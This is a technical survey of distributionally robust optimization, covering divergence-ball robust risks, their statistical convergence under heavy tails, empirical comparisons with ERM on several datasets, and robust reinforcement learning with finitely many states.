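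*What's in a ball?* (2015) warns that even an arbitrarily small KL ball around a heavy-tailed distribution contains distributions with infinite means. It suggests α-divergences, essentially the Cressie–Read family, as the alternative. These infinite means matter when the adversary raises the mean. In *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025), Van Parys and Zwart estimate the ordinary mean of a non-negative variable and want the estimate to rarely be too high. Their adversary therefore lowers the mean, so a heavy upper tail can't make the estimate infinite. They prove that a KL ball gives the least conservative estimate for this problem.

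An infinite robust risk is hard to detect from a sample. The plug-in estimate reweights n finite losses, so it is finite at every sample size. For a = 2.5 and k = 1.5, the part due to the largest loss grows like n^(1/15), so going from a thousand observations to a million increases it only about 1.6-fold.

### Consistency needs no more than a finite robust risk

Duchi and Namkoong proved that, for a single model, the plug-in estimate converges to the robust risk with probability one if E[f*(|ℓ|)] is finite. For Cressie–Read divergences with k > 1, this is again the k*-th moment condition. For KL, exp(|ℓ|) must have a finite mean, and an exponentially distributed loss with mean 1 narrowly fails this condition. The estimate still converges for that loss, because the halved loss meets the condition and halving a loss halves its robust risk. The theorem does not cover CVaR because it requires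 f to be finite for all large t.

The result for a learned model adds two conditions: the loss must be convex in θ, and the expected loss must grow without bound as θ goes to infinity within the parameter set. If the moment condition also holds near the robust solutions, the lowest plug-in robust risk converges to the lowest true robust risk, and the plug-in solutions approach the set of true solutions, which may contain more than one model. This works because the dual objective is an ordinary average for fixed θ, λ and η, so the law of large numbers applies, and convexity extends the convergence to the minimum. A continuous loss on a compact parameter set could replace convexity, but these arguments give no convergence rate.

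### The central limit theorem

To get errors of order 1/√n, Duchi and Namkoong assume the following:

- f(t) grows at least as fast as a multiple of t^k for some k > 1.
- Near the best robust model θ*, the loss is differentiable in θ and Lipschitz with a constant L(X) that may depend on the data point. Both L(X) and the loss at θ* have finite moments of order 2k*.
- θ* is unique. Around its minimum the dual objective is twice continuously differentiable in θ, λ and η, with a positive definite matrix of second derivatives, and some losses exceed η.

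Then √n(θ̂ − θ*) converges to a normal distribution with mean zero.

The order 2k* comes from the gradient of the dual objective. The worst-case weight on a data point grows like the loss to the power k* − 1, so the weighted gradient is of size ℓ^(k* − 1) · L(X). A central limit theorem for its average requires a finite second moment, which Hölder's inequality guarantees when ℓ and L have finite 2k*-th moments. The derivative with respect to λ contains ℓ^k*, whose second moment is also the 2k*-th moment of the loss.

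Linear regression shows how demanding these moment conditions are. Suppose the noise follows Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom and the loss is squared error. Least squares needs ν > 2 for a finite risk and a normal limit. The chi-square robust risk is finite only for ν > 4, and the theorem's moment condition on the loss holds only for ν > 8. At k = 1.5, these last two thresholds rise to 6 and 12. For KL, the robust risk is infinite at every ν.

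Between the thresholds, the plug-in estimate converges more slowly than 1/√n. For a Pareto loss with tail index a between k* and 2k*, the k*-th powers have a finite mean but infinite variance, and the error of their average is of order n^(−(1 − k*/a)). With a = 3 and the chi-square divergence, this is n^(−1/3).

The dual conditions can fail even for bounded losses. With an error rate of 0.1 and a chi-square radius of 4.5, as before, the adversary can only just move all probability onto errors. The plug-in robust risk is exactly 1 in the roughly half of samples where the observed error rate is above 0.1, and below 1 in the other half, so its limiting distribution can't be normal.

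### Why the √n rate comes back

Bounded losses satisfy all the moment conditions, so the central limit theorem also covers balls with k = 1.5, for which the minimax rate is n^(−1/3). These results are compatible because the theorem applies to a fixed distribution, while the minimax rate is determined by a worst-case distribution that changes with n.

A loss that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise shows how the 1/√n and n^(−1/3) rates are connected. With k = 1.5 and ρ = 0.5, the standard error of the plug-in robust risk is about 0.9/√n for p = 0.0001 and 3.8/√n for p = 10^(−8). The coefficient of 1/√n grows like p^(−1/6) as p shrinks, and the normal approximation is useful only when n is much larger than 1/p. If an adversary sets p near 1/n, the coefficient grows like n^(1/6), and dividing by √n gives n^(−1/3).

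### A gap in the printed covariance

The preprint gives the limiting covariance of θ̂ as V · Cov(w∇ℓ) · V, where w is the worst-case weight, H is the dual's Hessian in θ, λ and η, and V is the θ block of H⁻¹. This formula omits the sampling error in the estimates of λ and η, which in general shifts θ̂. The correct covariance is the θ block of H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the full gradient in θ, λ and η.

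The difference can affect the coverage of confidence intervals. Suppose X is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the loss is ½(θ − X)² − ½X², and the chi-square ball has radius 0.125. The robust risk is then ½θ² − θ + ½|θ|, which has its minimum at θ* = 0.5. The plug-in solution θ̂ is the sample mean minus half the sample standard deviation. The sample standard deviation hardly varies here, so the standard error of θ̂ is 1/√n. The printed formula gives 0.75/√n, because V is 1 and the weighted gradients are 0.75 and −0.75. A nominal 95% interval based on that formula would cover θ* about 86% of the time.

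### Finite samples without an upper bound

A tempting shortcut is to apply standard theorems on sample averages to the dual form. Li explains why this fails in general: λ and η range over an unbounded set, and the dual objective is typically not Lipschitz over all of it. For a single model with non-negative losses, however, cutting the loss off at a level B extends Duchi and Namkoong's bounded theorem:

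1. If no loss in the sample exceeds B, the cut changes nothing in the plug-in estimate.
2. The bounded theorem applies to the cut loss, with an error of order B · n^(−1/max(k*, 2)) up to logarithms.
3. The cut lowers the true robust risk by at most c times the k*-th root of E[(ℓ − B)₊^k*], by Hölder's inequality.

Suppose the loss is sub-Gaussian, meaning that it exceeds t with probability at most exp(−t²/(2σ²)). With B = 2σ√(log n), all n losses stay below B with probability at least 1 − 1/n, and the error from truncating the loss at B is smaller than the error in the second step. The old rate therefore still holds, with 2σ√(log n) in place of M. For a sub-exponential loss, which exceeds t with probability at most exp(−t/σ), 2σ log n replaces M.

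If the loss has only m finite moments, B has to grow like n^(1/m). For k* of at least 2, the total error is then of order n^(−(1/k* − 1/m)), up to logarithms. No method can do better than this exponent in the worst case. A loss of n^(1/m) with probability 1/n has an m-th moment of 1 and is missing from 37% of samples, yet it adds a constant times n^(−(1/k* − 1/m)) to the robust risk. Ordinary sampling error sets a further limit of 1/√n. The worst-case rates are therefore:

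| Finite moments of the loss | CVaR | Chi-square | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | possibly infinite risk | possibly infinite risk |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | no uniform rate | possibly infinite risk |
| 4 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/12) |
| all (bounded loss) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/3) |

*Non-asymptotic convergence rates for the plug-in estimation of risk measures* (2020) gives a more general result. Roughly, the plug-in error is of order n^(−1/(2q)) for any risk measure that is finite for all losses with q finite moments. Setting q = k* gives the same exponent as the formula above with m = 2k*. So with the 2k* finite moments used in the central limit theorem, the error is of order 1/√n for each suitable fixed distribution but n^(−1/(2k*)) for the hardest one.

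*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) treats sub-Weibull losses, whose tails fall like exp(−t^ϑ). These include sub-Gaussian losses (ϑ = 2), sub-exponential losses (ϑ = 1) and losses with heavier tails (ϑ < 1). For a single model, the empirical loss has an error of order 1/√n over a limited range of confidence levels. The paper defines its balls with integral probability metrics, which compare the averages of a chosen set of functions under two distributions, so the result doesn't carry over directly to f-divergence balls.

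### CVaR with little more than a finite mean

CVaR has k* = 1 and is the easiest member of the family for heavy tails. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume only that the m-th moment of every model's loss is at most some constant K, for an m between 1 and 2. They cut losses off at (Kn)^(1/m) and minimise the CVaR of the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess CVaR is at most 4/α times the Rademacher complexity of the losses plus

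(C/α) · K^(1/m) · n^(−(m − 1)/m), with C = 1/(m − 1) + √(8 log(1/δ)) + (2/3) log(1/δ).

They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent. The constants are large. For m = 1.5, K = 1, α = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the displayed term is still 0.89 at a million observations, although no loss in the class has a CVaR above 4.6. If dependence in the data decays exponentially, the rate is the same with n/log n in place of n.

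Mulumudi and colleagues state the same rate for the ordinary plug-in estimate, again with only a logarithmic dependence on 1/δ. As stated, this can't be right for heavy tails, because a single loss of αnx raises the plug-in CVaR by about x, and for a Pareto loss the probability of such an observation falls only as a power of x. A very small δ therefore requires a much wider error margin than a logarithmic dependence allows.

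When a share ε of the data points may be corrupted, one method combines truncation with a median of means. It splits the sample into blocks, averages the truncated dual loss within each block, and minimises the median of these averages over the model and η. Corruption adds an error of order (Kε)^((m − 1)/m)/α. This minimisation is feasible only in low dimensions.

*Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails* (2020) assumes a finite second moment and uses separate samples to estimate the quantile and the mean above it. For the mean, it allows several robust estimators, including median of means and truncated means, with errors of order √(variance × log(1/δ)/n). The quantile step succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−3nα/14). For α = 0.01, this lower bound is 77% at n = 1,000 and more than 99.99% at n = 5,000.

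The choice of model can be unstable even when the error in CVaR is small. Mulumudi and colleagues construct a choice between two models whose losses have finite moments only up to order p, for a p between 1 and 2. One model is strictly better, yet changing a single data point flips the plug-in choice with probability at least of order n^(−(p − 1))/(log n)². That probability goes to zero, but only as a power of n.

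### Trimming outliers

Truncation protects against rare large losses that belong to the population. Corrupted data raise a different problem, because the robust risk gives extra weight to the points most likely to be errors. *DORO* therefore discards the fraction ε of the data with the largest losses before computing the robust risk. If the clean loss has a finite m-th moment at the fitted model, the excess robust risk is at most of order ε^(1 − 1/m) for CVaR and, for m > 2, ε^(1/2 − 1/m) for chi-square. Lower bounds match both exponents.

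Hölder's inequality explains the gap between CVaR and chi-square. Dropping the largest fraction ε of losses changes their mean by at most a constant times ε^(1 − 1/m) and their second moment by at most a constant times ε^(1 − 2/m). The bound on the mean gives the factor for CVaR. Chi-square takes the square root of a second moment, so its factor is ε^(1/2 − 1/m). With m = 4 and 1% outliers, the factors are 0.03 for CVaR and 0.32 for chi-square. These bounds assume unlimited data. Setting ε = 1/n in the chi-square factor gives the finite-sample exponent found above, because a missing rare event and a corrupted point cause the same kind of error.

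### Bounds that involve only the best model's loss

Most of the conditions so far apply to every model in the class, or at least to every model near the optimum. Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, bound the ordinary excess risk using only the best model's loss. If the ball contains P, the fitted model's true risk is at most its worst-case risk over the ball. That is at most the best model's worst-case risk, because the fitted model minimises worst-case risk. The excess risk is therefore at most the difference between the best model's worst-case risk and its true risk. The argument needs no covering number and no bound on the other models' losses.

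This approach requires the ball to contain P. A chi-square ball around the sample never contains P when the data are continuous, so Zeng and Lam prove their chi-square theorem for data with finitely many values. For ten equally likely values and 95% confidence, the theorem holds only for n above 40 trillion, with a radius of about 32/n and excess risk of at most 8.4/√n times the best model's largest loss. For continuous data, they suggest centring the ball on a smoothed or parametric estimate of P, which introduces an approximation error. *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework* (2022) gives a bound for any centre. For large n, this bound uses the standard deviation of the best model's loss instead of its maximum, though the maximum must still be finite.

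Wasserstein balls can contain a continuous P. Zeng and Lam's theorem for these balls requires that exp(‖X‖^b) have a finite mean for some b > 1 and that the best model's loss be Lipschitz in the data. The rate is n^(−1/max(d, 2)) for data in d dimensions, so the bound doesn't depend on the complexity of the model class but depends heavily on d. Because all these balls shrink as n grows, the bounds don't apply to the robust risk at a fixed radius.

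### Conditions and what fails without them

Unless a row says otherwise, the radius is fixed.

| Condition | Proof step that uses it | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite k*-th moment (Cressie–Read, k > 1) | Hölder's inequality in the dual form | The robust risk is infinite at every positive radius |
| Finite exponential moment (KL) | The average of exp(ℓ/λ) in the dual form | The robust risk is infinite, for example for every Pareto loss |
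| Loss between 0 and M | Talagrand's inequality, the bias bound and the interval for η | The worst-case rate can drop to n^(−(1/k* − 1/m)) with m moments |
| 2k* moments of the loss and of L(X) | Central limit theorem for the dual's gradient | Errors can shrink more slowly than 1/√n even for a fixed distribution |
| Loss Lipschitz in θ with a common constant | Finite cover of the model class | The bound for one model may not extend to a learned model |
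| Convex loss, or continuous loss on a compact set | Passing from convergence at each θ to convergence of the minimum | Plug-in solutions may not approach the true ones |
| Unique optimum and positive definite second derivatives of the dual | Quadratic approximation around the optimum | The limit need not be normal, though consistency can still hold |
| More than one finite moment (truncated CVaR) | Balance between truncation bias and variance | CVaR may be finite, but no rate holds for all distributions |
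| P inside a shrinking ball (Zeng and Lam) | The worst-case risk bounds the fitted model's true risk | The argument breaks down, as it does for continuous data and a chi-square ball around the sample |
| Finite second moment (shrinking ball) | The largest loss is small compared with √n | The interval loses its chi-square calibration |

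## Tests on real data and the choice of ball, 2018 to 2026

A fixed-radius guarantee ensures low loss on every distribution in the ball, including the distribution of every subgroup above a certain size. A subgroup that makes up a fraction α of the population has a distribution that gives each member a weight of 1/α and everyone else 0, so the mean squared weight is 1/α. A chi-square ball of radius ρ allows a mean squared weight of up to 1 + 2ρ, so a radius of 4.5 covers every subgroup with at least 10% of the population, and a radius of 50 covers those with at least about 1%.

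The guarantee doesn't cover shifts outside the ball. For example, the distributions in the plug-in ball only reweight the training images, so they include no images altered pixel by pixel. *Nested Stochastic Algorithm for Generalized Sinkhorn distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) tested such alterations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. On clean images, ERM, an f-divergence method and a method based on Sinkhorn distance (a smoothed version of Wasserstein distance) did about equally well. On altered images, the Sinkhorn method was more accurate than the other two.

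Robust models can still do better than ERM outside the ball. Duchi and Namkoong simulated 100 points with five features, labelled each point by which side of a plane it fell on, and randomly flipped 10% of the labels. They then rotated the plane in the test data. With k = 1.5 and ρ = 0.5, the ball contains rotations of up to about 39 degrees. ERM had the lowest average loss without rotation, and the k = 1.5 model had the lowest at large rotations. Some of that gain may come from more cautious predictions, because the hinge loss they used penalises confident errors more than hesitant ones.

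### Digits, crime rates and dog breeds

For a test on real data, Duchi and Namkoong took 60,000 images of handwritten digits and replaced up to 10% of them with typewritten ones. They trained a small neural network on these images and fitted linear classifiers to its features with logistic loss. Neither ERM nor the robust method, a chi-square ball of radius 50, used any information about which images were typewritten. Test errors on typewritten digits were:

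| Typewritten share in training | ERM | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.35% | 16.78% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.40% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% |
| 1.67% | 5.07% | 3.82% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% |

When typewritten digits make up 10% of the training data, the robust classifier makes 71% fewer errors than ERM. When there are none, reweighting cannot add any, and the error barely changes. For the digit 6, it rises from 35.6% to 38.4%. At 0.1%, typewritten digits are too rare for the ball to cover them fully, but reweighting within the ball can still raise their share to 32%, which may explain the gain at that level. The error on handwritten digits rose by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

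Six images per digit of the new, typewritten kind cut ERM's error by 5.2 points, while the robust method never improved on ERM by more than 1.7 points.

The second dataset describes 2,118 US communities by 122 attributes, and the task is to predict violent crime per head. Duchi and Namkoong randomly split the data into training and test sets 50 times, so this experiment measured large losses without distribution shift. They compared the chi-square ball with lasso, ridge and elastic net, which limit the size of the coefficients. The robust method had a similar or slightly higher median loss and a much lower maximum. As ρ increased from 0.001 to 10, the maximum fell and the median rose slowly.

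The third dataset has photographs of 120 dog breeds, with 100 training images per breed. A prediction counted as correct if the right breed was among the five highest-scoring. Accuracy on each method's worst breed was 17% for the robust method and 3% for ERM. The robust method also raised average accuracy from 28% to 38%, although robustness usually lowers average performance somewhat. Duchi and Namkoong suspect a regularisation effect. Class imbalance may also contribute, since they trained a separate classifier for each breed, with 100 images of that breed and 11,900 of others.

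### Groups that shrink as users leave

A subgroup's share can also depend on the model. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studied services that retrain on data from their current users. If a group has a high loss, more of its members leave. The next training set then contains less data from that group, and the group's loss may rise further.

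Their simplest example estimates a single number for two groups, one at −1 and the other at 1, with squared loss. Equal numbers of new users join each group in every round, and existing users stay with probability e^(−loss). The fair estimate is 0, but ERM uses the mean, which moves towards the larger group. If that group's share is (1 + ε)/2, the mean moves by ε and the group's loss falls from 1 to about 1 − 2ε. More of its members then stay, so the imbalance grows by a factor of 3/e, or about 1.10, in the next round and keeps growing after that.

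With a chi-square ball, the robust estimate is exactly 0 as long as the ball contains equal shares for the two groups. Both groups then have the same loss, and the imbalance shrinks by a factor of e each round. For ρ = 0.1, the ball contains equal shares whenever both groups' actual shares are between about 30% and 70%.

In a simulated classification task, ERM's accuracy on the minority group fell sharply after about 300 rounds in most runs, while the robust classifier's stayed near 80%. Hashimoto and colleagues also trained autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American and Standard American English, and 1,000 crowd workers tried them. For the African-American tweets, robust training raised the median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the retention rate from 0.70 to 0.85, with slightly worse results for the other tweets. These figures come from simulated rounds based on survey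 answers, and the workers typed assigned tweets, so the researchers didn't observe real users leaving. They advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the groups it implicitly protects may differ from the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination.

### When classification leads back to ERM

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the robust problem can return the same classifier as ERM. For error rates, this holds because the worst-case rate rises with the ordinary rate until the worst-case rate reaches 1.

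In practice, people train classifiers with a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss, and count errors afterwards. The robust weight on a data point depends only on its loss and never falls as the loss rises. Hu and colleagues showed that for binary classifiers a solution of the robust problem therefore also solves an ERM problem with a steeper loss, at least to first order. For example, the dual form for KL averages exp(ℓ/λ). The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is positive for a correct prediction and larger for a more confident one. At λ = 1 the dual therefore averages 1 + e^(−m), and minimising this is the same as minimising the exponential loss used in boosting.

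With unlimited data and a model class that contains every function, both the steeper loss and the original loss lead to the best classifier for the training distribution. The linear classifiers in the digit experiment form a much smaller class, so a steeper loss can change their predictions and may make them more accurate on rare groups.

Distributionally robust training can increase error. Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight datasets with a KL ball of radius 0.5, and ordinary error was higher than with ERM on all eight. Under the worst shift in class shares, the robust method had lower error than ERM on two datasets, tied on one and had higher error on five.

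Their remedy is to let the adversary change only the shares of groups that the user specifies. All points in a group then have the same weight, so the adversary can't single out misclassified points. On the Adult income data, with classes as the groups, this reduced error under the worst class shares from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%.

### Outliers

A steeper loss also gives mislabelled points more influence. *DORO* demonstrates this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. With 5,049 training cases, CVaR and chi-square models were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then removed the 200 cases with the highest loss under ERM, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 cases were gone. Both robust methods became accurate and stable. When the researchers randomly flipped 20% of the remaining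 labels, both methods got much worse again, while ERM hardly changed. The flips are the stronger evidence, since removing the hardest cases makes the task easier and may discard valid data.

The *DORO* researchers tested their trimming method, which drops the largest losses, on COMPAS, on CelebA (hair colour in photographs of faces) and on CivilComments (toxicity in online comments). Accuracy on the worst group, in percent, was:

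| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | Chi-square | CVaR, trimmed | Chi-square, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 67.2 |

The gain over ERM is large only on CelebA, where the untrimmed methods lowered average accuracy from 95% to about 83%. On the two larger datasets the margins of error are 1.5 to 4.4 points, so several of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The researchers also used group labels in the validation data to pick the best model, and these labels are often unavailable.

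*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises the trimming algorithm for having no convergence guarantee. The algorithm can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data, because it uses the current model's losses to choose which points to drop.

### Networks that fit every training point

Large neural networks can reach zero loss on every training point. Every reweighting of the sample then has zero loss too, so the plug-in robust risk can't be used to choose between models that fit the data perfectly. The training algorithm determines which of these models is learned.

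Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that reweighting often leads to the same model as ERM. Their argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than data points. Each gradient step changes the parameters by a weighted combination of the training inputs, so the total change stays in the space that the inputs span, whatever the weights are. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one change in that space fits every label, so all methods that reach zero loss from the same starting point end at the same model.

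They proved a similar result for very wide networks with squared loss. For linear classifiers with logistic loss, reweighting methods whose weights settle at positive values converge to the same decision boundary as ERM, the one with the widest margin. A penalty on the parameters makes a substantial difference only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data.

These theorems assume that training continues indefinitely. The CelebA gains came from a neural network, but the researchers chose the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which is a form of early stopping. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping can help on some easy tasks, but they cite tests on real applications where robust methods still didn't significantly outperform ERM.

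### Shifting the inputs without the labels

A ball around the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y also contains distributions in which labels depend differently on inputs. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped at random at every value of X, so the best classifier has a 10% error rate in every group defined by X. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is still 1, because the worst tenth of cases are all errors.

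*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) avoids this by reweighting X while leaving the distribution of Y given X unchanged. It uses the CVaR over X of the expected loss given X, which is 0.1 in the example.

This quantity is harder to estimate because, with a single label per input, a high loss may reflect either a hard input or an unlucky label. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong assume that the expected loss varies smoothly with X, so the losses on similar inputs can help estimate it. For d features, their error bound is of order n^(−(p−1)/(d+1)), where p is a tuning parameter. At p = 2 and d = 9, halving the bound requires 1,024 times as much data, though their method performed better in experiments than this rate suggests.

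The relation between inputs and labels may also differ between groups. In data on reoffending, unmeasured factors such as income or location can change how the type of crime relates to the outcome. A large enough joint ball covers such differences, but a guarantee for shifts in X alone doesn't, so the same paper includes a version that allows for limited confounding of this kind.

### Choosing f and ρ

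A modeller who knows the share α of the smallest group that needs protection can use it to choose a radius. Hashimoto and colleagues and *DORO* both use a chi-square radius equivalent to ½(1/α − 1)², but the calculation at the start of this section shows that ½(1/α − 1) is enough. For α = 0.1, the two radii are 40.5 and 4.5. A classifier's worst-case error rate reaches 1 when its ordinary error rate is 1.2% at the larger radius and 10% at the smaller one.

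Even the smallest group's true share of the data can be a poor guide to choosing α. In CelebA that share is about 0.8%, but the trimmed methods had their best worst-group accuracy at α = 0.25, and the best α for the untrimmed methods was also far above 0.8%. A very small α concentrates training on a few points, many of which may be outliers.

Duchi and Namkoong propose two ways to choose k and ρ by validation:

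1. Sort the data by the outcome Y and divide them into five equal groups. Hold out 20% of each group, train on the rest with various k and ρ, and choose the pair with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group.
2. Collect a small sample from a group that is harder than average, and choose the pair with the lowest loss on it.

They tested both methods on simulated regressions whose coefficients depend on a hidden number G between 0 and 1. The training set had 1,000 observations, with G usually closer to 1 than to 0. The first method balanced average loss and loss at G = 0, though it was somewhat conservative. The second used 100 extra observations with G = 0.5. It gave low loss at G = 0 with little increase in average loss, even though the extra sample came from a quite different group.

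When the user has specified groups, Hu and colleagues suggest a more direct trade-off. For small chi-square balls, the worst-case error is the ordinary error plus the standard deviation of error rates across groups, multiplied by a factor that grows with the square root of the radius. Cross-validation can estimate both the ordinary error and the standard deviation, and the user decides how much ordinary error to accept in exchange for more equal error rates across groups.

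Choosing an f with a smaller k gives more protection to rare groups, but it requires more data and more finite moments. Hashimoto and colleagues chose the chi-square ball partly because it outperformed the other f-divergence balls in their tests.

No theorem can determine the right ball from the training data alone. The same sample is compatible with a future population identical to P and with one dominated by a hidden group, and the two need different radii. Choosing the ρ with the lowest robust risk doesn't work, because every model's robust risk is lowest at ρ = 0. Validation on a random part of the data measures performance without any shift. The modeller therefore has to add information or an assumption about the shift, such as group labels, an extra sample or a guess that future groups will resemble quintiles of the outcome. Duchi and Namkoong list a general theory for choosing the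 ball as an open problem. *DORO* tests several ways to select models without group labels, including picking the lowest CVaR on validation data, and finds none satisfactory.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) compared several robust methods with standard neural network training on 14 tabular datasets. The paper's own optimiser, ALSO, did best on most of them. The choice of datasets favours robust methods, since the data have properties such as distribution shift, class imbalance or heavy-tailed outcomes.

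Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) studied TabPFN-3, a network pretrained to make predictions on tables, in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*. In their simulation, two of the four groups together made up 90% of the training data. The network's average accuracy across the four groups was about 66%, but its accuracy on the worst group was about 31%.

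One version of Kim and colleagues' remedy clusters the training cases within each class and minimises the loss on the worst cluster, so it needs no group labels. It adjusts only 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the network. On five tabular benchmarks, its average accuracy on the worst group was substantially higher than that of the unadjusted network and of the other robust methods tested without group labels. The method combines two earlier remedies. The adversary can change only the shares of the clusters, much as Hu and colleagues proposed, and pretraining provides a better starting point, which Zhai and colleagues recommended because reweighting alone may not change the final model.

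## Robust reinforcement learning with finitely many states, 2021 to 2026

In the problems so far, the adversary reweights the data once. Reinforcement learning trains a system to make a sequence of decisions, each of which affects the situation it faces next, so a changed environment can worsen its performance at every step. Engineers often train such systems in a simulator, whose friction, delays or sensor noise never quite match those of the real machine. Panaganti and Kalathil (2021) proved in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* that a system trained without accounting for this mismatch can do as badly in the worst case as one that acts at random.

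### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process has S states and A actions. In state s, action a earns a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1 and leads to a random next state s′, whose distribution depends on s and a. A policy chooses the action in each state. Its value V(s) is the expected total reward starting from s, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ below 1. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), no value exceeds H = 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. H is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

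In a robust Markov decision process (robust MDP), an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a set around a nominal model, and the robust value of a policy is its lowest value over that set. Iyengar introduced the framework in 2005, as did Nilim and El Ghaoui. The usual set has one divergence ball for each state–action pair, and the adversary chooses from each ball independently. This independence, known as (s, a)-rectangularity, keeps the problem tractable. Without any such structure, finding the best policy can be NP-hard, as Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, note. With it, some policy that never randomises is optimal, and the optimal robust value V* solves the robust Bellman equation:

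V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over Q in the ball of E_Q[V(s′)] }.

Robust value iteration starts from V = 0 and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation. If two value functions differ by at most d in every state, their expectations under any distribution Q also differ by at most d, and so do the minima over Q and the maxima over actions. After the update they differ by at most γd. Since γ < 1, the iteration converges to V*.

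### One update as a robust-risk problem

The inner minimum is a robust risk whose loss is the negative of the next state's value. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. The nominal expected value is 9. For a chi-square ball of radius 0.1, with f(t) = ½(t − 1)², the formula for two-valued losses gives a worst-case probability of 0.234 for the state worth 0, so the expected value falls to about 7.66. A KL ball of the same radius gives about 7.43. A total variation ball of that radius, with distance defined as half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, gives 8.

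Panaganti and Kalathil, Yang and colleagues, and several later papers use (t − 1)² for the chi-square divergence. With this scaling, a radius of 0.1 gives 8.05 and 0.2 gives 7.66.

The adversary's small effects accumulate over time. For example, a machine might earn 1 per step while it works, fail with probability 0.1 at each step, and earn nothing after a failure. With γ = 0.9, its nominal value is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or 5.26. In the worst case within the chi-square ball, the probability that the machine keeps working at each step is 15% lower, at 0.766 instead of 0.9. This reduces the machine's value by 39%, to 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.766), or 3.22.

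### How one-step errors add up

Most of the finite-sample theory assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. The learner draws n next states for each pair, nSA in total, puts the observed frequencies in place of the nominal probabilities, and runs robust value iteration. The proof of Yang and colleagues shows the standard pattern:

1. **Boundedness.** Every value lies between 0 and H, so the loss is bounded without any further assumption, and heavy tails can't occur.
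2. **Dual form.** For a fixed V, each update becomes a search over one or two numbers.
3. **Concentration.** For a fixed V and one state–action pair, the plug-in update has an error of order H/√n, apart from factors that depend on the ball. Covering all SA pairs adds only a logarithm.
4. **Covering.** As with ERM, the bound must hold for every V that the sample might produce. Updates never enlarge differences, so a grid of spacing ε is enough. It has about (1 + H/ε)^S points, and the logarithm of that number multiplies the required n by about S.
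5. **Accumulation.** A one-step error of e can grow to an error of He in the value. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can become an error of 1.

Together these steps give a value error of about H² √(S/n). Going from values to policies at most doubles this error, as in the ERM argument, so the learner needs about S²AH⁴/ε² samples to find a policy within ε of the best robust value.

The factor S comes from the cover, and for estimating V* the cover turns out to be unnecessary. Li, Wang and Si (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give a short argument. Write T for the true update, T̂ for the plug-in update and V̂ for the solution of V = T̂V. Then

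V̂ − V* = (T̂V̂ − T̂V*) + (T̂V* − TV*).

The first bracket is at most γ times the largest gap between V̂ and V*, so that gap is at most H times the largest entry of the second bracket. The second bracket involves only V*, which doesn't depend on the sample, so the bound for a fixed function is enough.

Even when V̂ is accurate, the policy that looks best under V̂ can lose up to about 2H times the error in V̂. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both the cover and this loss with a leave-one-out argument, in which they compare the estimate with a nearly identical one that doesn't depend on the samples in question.

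### What comes from the supervised theory

These papers take relatively little from Duchi and Namkoong, although the formulas are similar. Yang and colleagues call the 2018 paper on uniform performance the work most related to their own. They use only the k = 2 member of its Cressie–Read family, and they prove separate concentration bounds for total variation, chi-square and KL because the three dual forms differ too much for a single proof. Li and colleagues use the definition of the Cressie–Read family and cite the slow rates for k near 1 as a reason to let their bounds depend on the smallest transition probability. They give their own proofs for their dual forms and error bounds.

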